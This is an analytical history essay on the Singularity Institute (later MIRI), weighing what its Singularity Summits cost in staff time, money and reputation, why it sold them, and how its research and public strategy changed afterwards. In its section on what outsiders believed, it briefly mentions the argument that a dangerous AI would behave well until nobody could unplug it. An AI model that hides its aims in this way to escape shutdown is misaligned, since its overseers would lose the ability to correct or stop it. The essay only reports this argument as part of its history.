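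The institute had better uses for the half-year that Willey, its chief operating officer, spent on the Summit. It had recently lost a fifth of its annual budget to a contractor's theft in 2009, which was a major failure of hiring, internal controls or both, as Karnofsky wrote in the critique reproduced in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute critique*. Willey later consolidated the bank accounts so that three or four people checked them regularly, but other ordinary work went undone for years. When Muehlhauser became director and telephoned the institute's advisers, most of them told him that nobody there had ever asked for their advice. The Summit may not have caused these problems, since many young charities that don't organise conferences are also badly run.

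The conference also strained the institute's cash flow. In its 2011 plan, the institute wanted to arrange lines of credit to smooth out "recurring cash-flow pinches", which it blamed on costs such as payroll and renting event spaces. An organiser pays for a hall long before the last tickets are sold, so a Summit that covered its costs could still leave the institute short of money for part of the year.

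### Karnofsky's complaint and Muehlhauser's answer

Karnofsky complained in 2012 that the institute's activities did not match its goals. It wanted to build Friendly AI, or at least to develop theory that others could use to build it, but most of its time seemed to go to other work, and it published little for the number of people it employed. The other work did not seem to him to advance the theory or to engage the people most likely to matter in building advanced AI.

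His examples were LessWrong posts, rationality training and the popular books that Yudkowsky was planning. He did not name the Summit, though he added "other activities", which could have included it. He had not forgotten the conference, since he mentioned it elsewhere in the same critique as a possible reason for Thiel's and Kurzweil's support. Apparently he did not consider it the main drain on staff time.

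Judging by the salaries, he seems to have been right. Yudkowsky was the institute's highest-paid employee and its leading theorist, and in February 2011 his main task was turning the Sequences into two books. If he spent a whole year on them, they cost the institute $80,000 in salary, far more than the Summit's estimated staff bill. The institute treated the books as an interruption, since its 2011 plan was for him to finish them and then return to Friendly AI research.

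Karnofsky also considered the defence that the institute might be trying to make people more rational in general, hoping this would eventually bring it more and better support. He argued that it should then test whether its staff were unusually rational, and he had seen no such tests. This defence would not have helped the Summit anyway, since its talks were hardly training in rationality.

Muehlhauser answered that the institute had concentrated on movement-building because, until very recently, it had lacked the money and the community to start forming a Friendly AI team. He said the team would need at least a few million dollars a year and a community of able, altruistic people concerned about AI risk that was large enough to include a few exceptional mathematicians. He saw LessWrong, Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction and the Summit as the way to get both. He named Chalmers and Tomer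 Kagan, a donor who had joined the institute's board, as people the Summit had brought in.

Karnofsky replied that he had enjoyed all three but did not find them sufficient. His reason applies to any defence of the Summit as movement-building. A charity with a narrow task, such as working out how to give an AI safe goals, can promise specific results that outsiders can check. A charity that says it is reducing AI risk in general and is currently building a community gives donors much less to check, so they need stronger evidence that the people running it are exceptional. Seven years of conferences gave him little such evidence.

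Muehlhauser also makes research sound more expensive than it was. At the workshop of November 2012, four people spent one week on a problem at the institute's office and got a result they thought was worth one to three papers. This did not require millions of dollars. The institute had held small research gatherings before. Yudkowsky worked with de Blanc and Nick Hay in the summer of 2006 and with Herreshoff in the summer of 2009, and about a dozen people came and went at the decision theory workshop of March 2010. An institute that could put on a Summit every year could have held such gatherings more often and published the results.

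Muehlhauser has a better case when it comes to people. Mihály Barasz, who took part in the November workshop, worked at Google and was one of the eight donors behind the institute's matching appeal that winter. Movement-building was supposed to find people like him, a mathematician who cared enough about AI risk to give both his money and a week of his time. It is unclear whether he first came across the institute through a Summit, LessWrong or a friend.

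### Why the institute sold the Summit

In August 2011 the institute still planned to expand the Summit. Sixteen months later it sold the conference to Singularity University. As part of the sale, the institute agreed to change its name and to help produce the Summit in some later years.

Muehlhauser gave the main reason in the December 2012 letter. He called the change the biggest shift in the institute's operations since 2006. He wrote that the institute had mostly worked on movement-building for twelve years, and that it was time to say "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research". On this account, the Summit had been a necessary stage that the institute had now completed.

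There are reasons to be cautious about this account. Muehlhauser was asking the same readers for donations towards a $115,000 matching offer, and a charity raises money more easily by announcing that a task is complete than by admitting that it took too long. The letter also made money sound like the only obstacle to hiring researchers, but four months later, in its strategy for 2013, MIRI said it might not hire any mathematicians that year. It was somewhat short of money for hiring, but more importantly, it still had to learn how to produce the research efficiently. The movement had produced people MIRI could invite to small workshops, which were a cheaper way to learn this than hiring.

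MIRI gave two further reasons in the same strategy for putting less effort into outreach. One was that it doubted additional outreach was worth much. It acknowledged that the Summits and its other public work had reached thousands of people and greatly enlarged its network, but past success does not show that the next event will do as well. Suppose 800 people attend a Summit every year and half of them have been before. The seventh event then reaches 400 new people for the price of a conference for 800. Something like this may have been happening, since the Summit's audience had probably not grown much since 2006, though nobody seems to have counted the returning visitors.

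MIRI also thought that two universities were better placed to do the work. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which Bostrom directed, had increased its outreach on AI, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, which Tallinn had helped to found, was about to start. Both had a prestige that MIRI could not match. MIRI pointed to the press coverage of the Cambridge centre in November 2012, which included a CNET article headed "Killer robots? Cambridge brains to assess AI risk". The headline was sensational, but the centre had got international attention just by announcing its plans. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* supported MIRI's judgement, because it did more to make AI risk a respectable subject than any of the Summits had.

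However, MIRI had already sold the Summit when it reached these conclusions, after dozens of hours of planning between January and March 2013 and advice from more than twenty outsiders. Its doubts about outreach therefore better explain why it did not replace the conference with something similar than why it sold the Summit. Other changes probably mattered as much in 2012. Vassar, who had presided over the Summits since 2009, had moved to another organisation. Muehlhauser had replaced him as the institute's leader and wanted to publish research, and Karnofsky had just publicly criticised the institute for doing too little of it. There was also a buyer, and the institute put most of the proceeds into a fund for Friendly AI.

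MIRI was still co-producing the Summit in April 2013, after the sale, but said that this now took only "limited effort". The institute could have tried handing over the organising several years earlier while keeping its name on the event.

### Whether research increased after the sale

Muehlhauser estimated that MIRI had made about as much public progress on Friendly AI research in 2013 as from 2000 to 2012 combined, and possibly more. He used "Friendly AI research" roughly as Yudkowsky would, which excluded the study of how an intelligence explosion might unfold. He called the estimate subjective, but he listed the works from both periods, so readers can count them.

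The earlier output consists of three mostly non-technical works by Yudkowsky, his long account of a new decision theory, and three somewhat technical papers by de Blanc and Daniel Dewey. The 2013 output consists of five papers and seven technical reports. The logician Alfred Tarski had proved that a sufficiently powerful formal language cannot define which of its own sentences are true. In one of the 2013 papers, Christiano and his co-authors showed that such a language can still assign probabilities to its own sentences and describe those probabilities almost exactly. In another, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff asked how an AI that relies on mathematical proof could trust a successor that reasons in the same way, since a consistent system of proof cannot show that everything it proves is true.

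| Way of counting | 2000–2012 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Each work separately | 7 | 12 |
| The seven technical reports as one work | 7 | 6 |
| The same, with two works moved back to 2012 | 9 | 4 |

It is fair to count the seven reports as one, because they all recorded progress from a single week-long workshop in December and the weeks before it. The two works in the last row could belong to either period. The main result of one, on Tarski's theorem, came from the November 2012 workshop, before the sale. The other is a short philosophical paper by Muehlhauser and Chris Williamson, which MIRI dated to 2012 in its strategy and to 2013 in its review.

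Muehlhauser's estimate holds on the middle count and looks too generous on the last one. Even then, four works in one year is nearly six times the earlier average of about 0.7 a year. Counting works is crude, since one may be worth ten others, but MIRI clearly published Friendly AI research much faster in 2013.

MIRI did not necessarily do research much faster in 2013. Muehlhauser said that if unpublished work counted, Yudkowsky alone had made far more progress from 2000 to 2012 than MIRI and its workshops made in 2013. Yudkowsky had worked out early versions of many of the open problems between 2003 and 2009, and one method in his 2013 paper with Herreshoff dated from that time, so some of the increase in published research came from writing up old ideas. Muehlhauser also left out research that MIRI had made possible but not produced, such as most of the decision theory by Wei Dai and others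 on LessWrong. Including it would make the earlier period look more productive. Outreach did produce some research in that period, though through a website rather than a conference.

Several other changes around the same time could explain the increase without the sale. The most important is probably MIRI's decision to publish, since 2013 was the first year it made public research its main aim. The end of rationality training is another strong candidate. In 2011 the institute ran a training camp from early June to mid-August, which probably took more of its researchers' time than a two-day conference in October. The Center for Applied Rationality took over that work, but MIRI lost a researcher when Salamon left to help run it.

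Muehlhauser's explanation for choosing technical research hardly involves the Summit. In a conversation that MIRI (2014) transcribed, he told Karnofsky and two AI researchers, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, that strategic research, community-building and rationality training had kept MIRI busy for most of its history. He said the Center for Applied Rationality, the Centre for Effective Altruism and the Future of Humanity Institute were now doing that work. The Summit could count as community-building, but he did not single it out. He also gave reasons that had nothing to do with having more time. He thought nobody else would make the technical progress, and that mathematical problems attracted more capable people and more academic interest.

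The staff list also suggests that the sale freed little research time. Neither Vassar nor Willey was among MIRI's full-time employees at the end of 2013, so selling the Summit saved money, including salaries, but did not give the organisers time for mathematics. The institute had also held its successful November 2012 workshop just four weeks after a Summit, so it could evidently run both.

The sale was probably a minor cause of the increase. The Summit's larger drawback may have been that it distracted the institute's leaders, who kept planning the next conference when they could have been asking why Yudkowsky's results remained unpublished. If they had dropped the Summit in 2009, they might have held the 2013 workshops two or three years earlier, though they would have known fewer people to invite.

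### MIRI's return to public communication

MIRI later reversed its 2013 decision. In early 2024 its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, wrote that from about 2006 to 2012 the organisation had mainly tried to establish communities and fields of study concerned with threats to humanity and with good reasoning. He gave the rationality community, not the Summit, as his example. He wrote that MIRI had worked on the mathematical foundations of safe AI from 2013, and on research that involved more engineering from 2017 to 2020. Nate Soares, who then led MIRI, had said in December 2020 that the 2017–2020 research had largely failed.

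MIRI told supporters in its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) that "broad public communication and policy change" was now its top priority. It had become more pessimistic about anyone solving the technical problem in time, and somewhat more hopeful that governments would agree to halt the most advanced AI development for a very long time. By December MIRI (2024) was setting up several new teams for this work and had just over two years of reserves. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers that argues for such a halt.

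MIRI gave up a large public event in favour of research, but about ten years later it concluded that research was unlikely to succeed and started rebuilding its ability to address the public. This appears to undercut the 2013 judgement, since continuing the Summit would at least have given MIRI an audience and years of practice at speaking to one.

But circumstances had changed greatly by 2023. Bourgon explained that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the OpenAI models behind the early versions of ChatGPT, had impressed some of his colleagues more than they expected, and that the public and policymakers had been surprisingly open to warnings about extinction. At a US Senate forum he attended that year, the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, began by asking participants how likely they thought an AI catastrophe was. Nobody could have arranged such a discussion in 2012. In 2013 MIRI had doubted the value of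 more outreach, but it was reasonable to think differently once the audience had changed.

Part of MIRI's earlier reasoning held up well. MIRI had expected people with more prestige to persuade more effectively, and Bourgon thought that public statements by Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent AI researchers, had been pivotal. Leaving persuasion to universities worked out less well in the long run, because Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute in April 2024.

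MIRI's new public work also has little in common with the Summit. MIRI now seeks a specific policy from governments, and it addresses officials, journalists and ordinary readers. The Summit sold tickets to technology enthusiasts and asked them for nothing in particular. In March 2023 *TIME* published an article by Yudkowsky calling for a worldwide moratorium on training large AI systems, and it was the magazine's most visited page for a week. The article must have reached many times more people than all seven Summits, with very little staff time.

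The later failure affects how much the institute lost by holding the Summits. In 2013 Muehlhauser could reasonably think that every month the institute had spent on conferences was a month taken from research that might make AI safe. If that research had little chance of succeeding in time, as MIRI now believes, the lost months were worth less than he thought. But one of Bourgon's colleagues dissented from the new strategy, arguing that research would remain MIRI's greater strength beyond the next few years. If that colleague is right, the eight or so months that the Summits may have taken from the institute's researchers were a real loss, though a smaller one than the time Yudkowsky spent on his books.

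## The cost of linking AI risk to optimistic futurism

Each Summit took staff time only until it ended, but damage to the institute's reputation could have lasted for years. The institute wanted people to take the danger of smarter-than-human AI seriously. The Summits, its main public event, shared a name and a star speaker with a movement that expected such machines to make life much better. If scientists and donors dismissed the institute because of that connection, the Summits may have reduced its support even in years when they made money.

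### Accelerating change and the intelligence explosion

In September 2007, the month of the second Summit, Yudkowsky spoke and wrote about the confusion the word "Singularity" was causing. In *Three Major Singularity Schools*, Yudkowsky (2007) separated three ideas that went by that name and gave each a core claim and a bolder "strong" claim.

He associated the idea of accelerating change with Kurzweil. Its core claim is that technology feeds on itself and speeds up, so the next few decades will bring more change than the last few, although people expect about the same amount. Its strong claim is that progress follows smooth curves, usually exponential, so anyone with good data can predict when a technology such as AI will arrive.

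Kurzweil argued this way at the 2009 Summit. According to press reports collected in Ross's *Singularity Summit 2009*, he said computing power had grown a trillionfold since 1890 and a billionfold in the last 25 years. Taken at face value, these figures mean that it doubled about every nine years until the mid-1980s and about every ten months afterwards. Kurzweil concluded that by around 2029 a single computer would match the storage and speed of a human brain.

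The intelligence explosion was Good's idea, and it was the view Yudkowsky himself held. Its core claim is that intelligence produces technology, so a technology that makes minds smarter creates a feedback loop. The strong claim is that each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, like a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement led to 0.9 others, one improvement would produce about ten in all before the process died out. If each led to 1.1 others, the fiftieth round alone would contain about 117 improvements, and the growth would continue until it met some physical limit.

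Yudkowsky called the remaining school the event horizon and credited it to the novelist Vernor Vinge, who coined the term "Singularity". Its strong claim is that once smarter-than-human minds exist, the future is completely unpredictable, because to know where the chess computer Deep Blue would move, you would have to play as well as it does. But someone who cannot predict Deep Blue's moves can still predict that it will try to win. The institute could not accept the strong claim, since choosing an AI's goals would be pointless if nobody could say anything about the result.

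According to Yudkowsky, the core claims of the three Singularity schools support each other, but their strong claims conflict. For example, a forecast for 2099 based on today's computing trends assumes that smarter minds won't speed up those trends. He found it "very annoying" when people mashed the schools together into "Singularity paste".

His essay is about speed and predictability, not whether the future will be good. Kurzweil's optimism came from an extra assumption, that people would merge with their machines. Three days before the first Summit, Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, quoted Kurzweil's prediction that AI "will reflect our values because it will be us" in an open letter, *The Singularity Summit and regulation of AI* (Hibbard, 2006). If that prediction is right, people can correct mistakes gradually, and the result should be good unless something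 goes wrong. In an intelligence explosion, however, a program may pass human ability before anyone can correct it. The result then depends on the goals its designers gave it, and the institute thought most goals would be disastrous.

Neither conclusion is certain. Technology that improves exponentially could also produce better weapons, and Hibbard pointed out that some people's values have caused others much misery. But people had little reason to fund Friendly AI research if they believed Kurzweil, and a strong reason if they believed Yudkowsky.

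### How much of the programme concerned AI risk

The table sorts the talks at three Summits by subject. The Summits are an early one (2007), one from the middle (2009) and the institute's last (2012). The titles come from MIRI's list, except for Ned Seeman's 2009 talk on DNA, which the list omits but the programme in Ross's collection includes. The table leaves out introductions, panels, group sessions and question sessions. A talk counts as AI risk if its title, or a report by someone who attended, shows that it was mainly about the danger from advanced AI or how to make such AI safe.

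| Subject | 2007 | 2009 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI risk | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Building or understanding AI, brains and minds | 6 | 13 | 4 |
| The Singularity and the future of technology | 9 | 5 | 3 |
| Other subjects, such as longevity and genetics | 1 | 7 | 6 |
| Total | 19 | 28 | 14 |

Seven of the 61 talks, about 11%, were about AI risk. In 2007 Yudkowsky spoke on Friendly AI, Omohundro on self-improving machines, and J. Storrs Hall on revising Isaac Asimov's fictional laws for keeping robots safe. In 2009 Salamon gave two talks on AI risk and Yudkowsky gave one, and in 2012 Muehlhauser gave the only one. People from the institute gave five of the seven, so the invited experts rarely discussed the danger.

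Some classifications are debatable. Titles alone would have put Yudkowsky's 2009 talk on cognitive biases and Salamon's closing talk that year in other rows, but reports show that both concerned AI. The Foresight Institute's *Yet More Thoughts on the Singularity Summit* likewise described both talks as being about how to produce a friendly AI. Seven other talks could arguably move into the first row, including Chalmers's in 2009 and Vinge's in 2012, on who should fear "first movers". Counting them would double the total to 14, or 23%. AI risk is no more prominent in the titles for 2008 and 2011, so its share in the table's three years is probably not unusually low.

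The "other" row includes some talks that were odd choices for a charity worried about human extinction. In 2009, for example, the novelist Gregory Benford spoke about his new longevity supplement business, according to Discover's *Singularity Summit 2009*.

In one respect, the count understates the attention AI risk received, because Salamon opened and closed the 2009 Summit. In her closing talk she put the risk from AI at 7%, which the correspondent for The New Atlantis (2009) took to mean the chance of the world ending. With about 7 billion people alive, that is an expected loss of 490 million lives. She asked the audience to think hard about the benefits and risks of the Singularity, and to fund AI research and the institute. The correspondent found this "a very underwhelming end to the summit", though the Foresight Institute's writer thought it was a very nice presentation. The talk was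 the institute's clearest chance to explain itself to the whole audience, and it came after two days of dense lectures.

### The objection

The argument that the Summits hurt the institute by linking it with optimistic futurism has four premises:

1. The Summits presented the Singularity mainly as Kurzweil's idea.
2. Outsiders therefore assumed that the institute shared his view.
3. This put off researchers and donors whom the institute needed.
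4. The institute could have won about as much support by presenting itself differently.

The last one matters because a bad association may still be worth having if it brings in enough people.

### Kurzweil's place at the Summits

According to MIRI's list, Kurzweil took part in all seven Summits, and Yudkowsky spoke at all but those in 2008 and 2012. In 2009 the master of ceremonies introduced Kurzweil as the reason everybody was there, and the correspondent for The New Atlantis thought there was some truth in this, since his books had stirred up so much interest. Kurzweil ran twenty minutes over his time that day, the only speaker to do so, and during the breaks people asked each other where he was. Other journalists also treated the event as his. Koski (2009), in *The Singularity Summit Was Near; It Has Now Come and Gone*, attributed the whole conference to his vision, and Popular Science's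 *Singularity Summit 2009* (2009) began with his concept of the Singularity.

On stage, he sometimes said nearly the opposite of the institute's message. In his talk on critics, he argued that if everything was going wrong, rapidly improving technology "will save us", as The New Atlantis quoted him. He gave three reasons against giving up dangerous technologies: people would lose the benefits, only a totalitarian government could enforce the ban, and the work would continue underground. He thought the best way to make AIs follow good values was for people to have those values now and talk about them more. By the institute's argument this was not nearly enough, because good people can build a machine that does not share their values.

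The programme also left out support for government regulation of intelligent machines, a position that has since become important. In his letter, Hibbard complained that none of the 2006 speakers seemed likely to call for regulation. He wanted treaties on intelligent weapons, like those on nuclear weapons, and a public movement like the one for consumer safety. Kurzweil thought that greater intelligence would always get round such measures, and the environmental writer Bill McKibben wanted to prohibit the new technologies altogether. Hibbard's preferred speaker was the sociologist James Hughes.

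The institute can't blame Kurzweil for this gap. Hibbard wrote that Yudkowsky was clear about the dangers but "equally clear about his contempt for any regulation", and thought the institute intended to build a friendly AI before governments could react. Government action is now MIRI's top priority, so the Summits missed an early chance to discuss it. Hughes did speak in 2007. In remarks published by the IEET, probably from that talk, he agreed that general AI was possible and dangerous, but disagreed with the Singularity's supporters about how alien it would be. He said his family had kept a gecko for about ten years and he had never felt any communication with it.

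In 2010 the Center for Genetics and Society's *The futures that don't need us, that didn't happen* reported that the Summit's reading list had only one cautious voice, the programmer Bill Joy, who had proposed giving up some technologies. This shows the same leaning toward optimism, though the judgement comes from a group critical of such technologies.

The Summits did give critics a platform. McKibben and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter spoke in 2006, and the science writer John Horgan debated Kurzweil in 2008. The New Atlantis's correspondent complained that the 2009 conference lacked an overall message. Stephen Wolfram, for example, was not worried about an AI built to find new knowledge, because killing people would not help it do so. Omohundro's 2007 talk on the drives of self-improving programs had already answered this, but nobody planned the programme so that an audience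 would hear both.

The first premise is right about who the star was but less accurate about the content, which was too scattered to present anyone's view clearly.

### What outsiders thought the institute believed

Journalists who paid attention could work out what the institute was for. Ronald Bailey of *Reason* is the best example. Bailey (2007) opened his report on that year's Summit, *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, by asking whether an AI might turn the whole Earth into computing material. Two years later he reported Salamon's warning that controlling an intelligence explosion would be like putting a leash on an exploding atomic bomb, and ended with her remark that a friendly AI was the "hardest goal humans have ever tried".

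Other listeners understood less about the risk. *The New Atlantis*'s correspondent described Salamon's opening talk as a standard speech about promise and peril, mostly promise, while the *Popular Science* reporter took it as a warning that AI could compete with people for resources. Glenn Derene of *Popular Mechanics* decided that if a computer began improving itself, he would unplug it and take a baseball bat to it. He noticed the danger but missed the argument that a dangerous AI would behave well until nobody could unplug it.

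The institute also encouraged the confusion. In the opening letter of its August 2011 plan, Vassar quoted a *New York Times* article by the virtual reality pioneer Jaron Lanier, who had written that these were "ideas with tremendous currency in Silicon Valley". Vassar introduced it as an article about the growing Singularity movement, and a reader would take the quotation as a compliment.

Jaron Lanier was attacking the movement. His article, "The First Church of Robotics", appeared on 9 August 2010, five days before that year's Summit. The Hannah Arendt Center's *Jaron Lanier* (2010), published the same day, called him the most important opponent of "the Singularity crowd". Lanier concluded that "What we are seeing is a new religion, expressed through an engineering culture", according to The Frailest Thing's *Jaron Lanier Wants to Secularize AI*, and he wanted engineers to keep religious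 ideas out of their work. His example of a place where people held these beliefs was Singularity University, not the institute, according to Connor's summary of the article in *We love our machines, so we tell stories about them* (2010).

Lanier did think the ideas were influential, so Vassar's quotation was accurate on this point. But the institute placed itself in Kurzweil's circle by using a criticism of that circle as proof of its own importance. In the same plan, the institute proposed to keep publishing articles on Kurzweil's website, KurzweilAI.net. It is hard to fault outsiders for not distinguishing the institute from Kurzweil's circle when the institute's own president did not.

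The connection also had a more direct drawback. Five days after the 2010 Summit, Hibbard (2010) called Kurzweil "the leading public voice about AI" in *AI is a Threat Despite Calming Voices* and criticised him for trying to calm people's fears of it. Hibbard thought AI was dangerous, and he saw Kurzweil, the Summit's main attraction, as part of the problem.

### The later critics

AI risk was still associated with the singularity after the institute no longer owned the Summit. *The Singularity Prophets* (Current Affairs, 2020) attacked famous people for worrying about an explosion in machine learning, "better known as the singularity", while ignoring racist search results and the sale of personal data. The article associated the word with an apocalypse, though, rather than with Kurzweil's good future. Yudkowsky had complained in 2007 about people who had heard only that some nerds expected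 something huge to happen and dismissed the idea as "geek religion".

In 2024 the AI researcher Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres made a broader criticism in a paper on what they called TESCREAL, an acronym for transhumanism, Extropianism (an early movement for remaking human beings through technology), singularitarianism, Cosmism, Rationalism, Effective Altruism and longtermism. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, on the website of Gebru's research institute, DAIR, presents the paper as explaining how building AGI became such an important goal. In *TESCREAL*, Torres summarises the paper's claim that the race to build AGI came out of a movement that began in the early 1990s and has roots in eugenics. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute reports that the paper's evidence for the link to eugenics includes the movement's emphasis on IQ. Globaia's guide to the paper lists the Singularity Institute,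 Singularity University and the Summit under singularitarianism.

The Summit's history partly supports the claim about the AGI race, since DeepMind found its first investor there. But Gebru and Torres would probably have included the institute even if it had never held a conference, because Yudkowsky founded the Rationalist community, which has its own letter in the acronym. Their argument also doesn't depend on confusing his views with Kurzweil's. Both men thought that advanced AI would change everything, and Vassar wrote in his 2011 letter that AI with the right goals could bring "unprecedented well-being". An organisation that spoke only of danger might still have been included.

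The TESCREAL label is also less useful for judging the institute's work than it appears. Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* doubts that the label is very informative. It covers both Kurzweil, who argued against giving up dangerous technologies, and Yudkowsky, who now wants governments to halt the most advanced AI, so knowing only that someone belongs to the group isn't enough to tell what they want done about AI.

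### Whether the association drove people away

The best contemporary evidence that the institute was losing researchers comes from a LessWrong user called multifoliaterose, a graduate student in pure mathematics, the field from which the institute hoped to recruit. The student's *Existential Risk and Public Relations* (2010) argues that when an advocate makes a claim that listeners find incredible, they think less of the cause too. Yudkowsky had made such claims, including that if a meteorite hit him, Vassar would take responsibility for getting the planet to safety, and a colleague would have the job of spotting another Eliezer Yudkowsky. Most of the clever people the student had met who knew of Yudkowsky did not believe him, and this had made them less willing to think about threats to humanity. The student concluded that giving to the institute probably did harm, and advised donors to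 withhold donations until its staff took more care.

The post does not give the number of people involved. Shulman thought the institute had helped the cause overall, despite doing some damage. In February 2014 the student added that the post had relied on a somewhat unrepresentative picture of the institute, and that the concerns were legitimate but mattered less than they had seemed.

Even if the student was right, the problem was Yudkowsky's manner, not the Summit. The post doesn't mention Kurzweil. In the comments, one of the institute's defenders treated the Summit as a remedy, calling it a well-run conference full of AGI researchers, the people the institute most wanted to impress. "Full" was an exaggeration, but Hassabis, Legg and Ben Goertzel, all trying to build AGI, spoke that weekend. The student had begun posting during the conference and later listed doing so first among the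 mistakes in *Reflections on a Personal Public Relations Failure*.

Another LessWrong post, *How to improve the public perception of the SIAI and LW?*, lists what an outsider might conclude about the community, including that it discredits mainstream experts, scares people into donating money, and believes in heaven and hell in the form of a good or bad Singularity. A conference could make the community look more like a religion, and one reader of The New Atlantis's coverage compared the Singularity to the Rapture, when some Christians expect God to take believers up to heaven. But most of the other items on the list have nothing to do with the Summit.

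Many AI researchers also rejected the danger itself. According to Hibbard, a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main professional society, suggested in August 2009 that experts should tell the public how unlikely the "radical outcomes" were. The institute would have met this resistance under any name, because its central claim concerned one of those outcomes.

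MIRI's choice of name is the most direct evidence that the old image was a problem. MIRI announced that it had agreed to change its name when it sold the Summit, to avoid confusion between the Singularity Institute and Singularity University. It then did market research on a new name. Researchers said they could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan", and advised a general name because an organisation's work can change. MIRI gave the Santa Fe Institute and Stanford's AI laboratory as examples, and said the new name suited its move towards technical research.

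This does not show that anyone turned down a job because of the word "Singularity". The contract required a change anyway, and researchers might have disliked a name such as "Friendly AI Institute" for the same reason. Still, the institute chose a name that mentioned neither the Singularity nor any danger. It presumably would not have chosen such a name if it had thought the old one was attracting researchers.

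The evidence on donors suggests that optimistic futurism did not drive them away. Thiel seems to have taken the institute for a champion of faster progress, so a gloomier conference might have lost it his donations. Karnofsky already took AI risk seriously, so Kurzweil's optimism was not why he declined to recommend the institute.

The objection's third premise is therefore plausible for researchers but probably false for the donors of the time. If the image put off even one good mathematician, that was a serious loss for an institute with so few researchers. Nobody has identified such a person, but people who dismiss an organisation as cranks rarely tell it why.

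### Whether another kind of conference would have worked as well

Kurzweil brought in an audience that the institute could not have attracted by itself. The Popular Science reporter wrote that he was the man everyone had come to see. Bailey counted about 600 people in 2007, and the website *Singularity Hub* reported more than 800 in 2009. A two-day meeting on Friendly AI would probably have drawn less than a tenth as many, since hardly anyone had heard of the subject. Famous speakers also helped the institute recruit others, as it said in its 2011 plan. Chalmers wrote his paper because he was invited to a Summit, and he might have refused an invitation to a meeting whose organizers seemed to have already decided that AI was a threat.

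A smaller audience would have cost the institute less than these numbers suggest. The Summits made little or no money after staff time, so the main financial loss would have been donations. If the 2011 event brought in $25,000 to $50,000 in new small gifts and half the audience had stayed away, the institute might have lost $12,500 to $25,000. A small meeting would also have been cheaper to organise, and its attendees would have been more likely to help with the research. The 2013 workshops suggest that small meetings could work, but by then MIRI had clear problems to offer and several years' worth of contacts, some of them from the Summits, and it had neither in 2006.

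The institute could also have made changes without losing Kurzweil. It could have repeated Yudkowsky's 2007 talk on the three schools at the start of every Summit, invited someone to argue for regulation, and given Salamon's closing slot to a well-known scientist who was worried about AI. Perhaps 20 of the 61 talks could have been about AI risk without driving the audience away, since it sat through lectures on quantum computing and DNA. These changes would have cost little. The institute seems to have kept the programme broad because it did not see the association with optimistic futurism as a serious problem until late.

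The name would have been harder to fix. The founders chose "Singularity Institute" in 2000, when they wanted to bring the Singularity about as fast as possible, and they kept it after Yudkowsky changed his mind. In 2005, Kurzweil's best-seller made the word famous with a different meaning. Even without the Summits, the institute would have had to explain for years that it did not mean what Kurzweil meant. Seven conferences with him on stage made this harder, but most of the damage probably came from the name, which the institute could have dropped in 2003.
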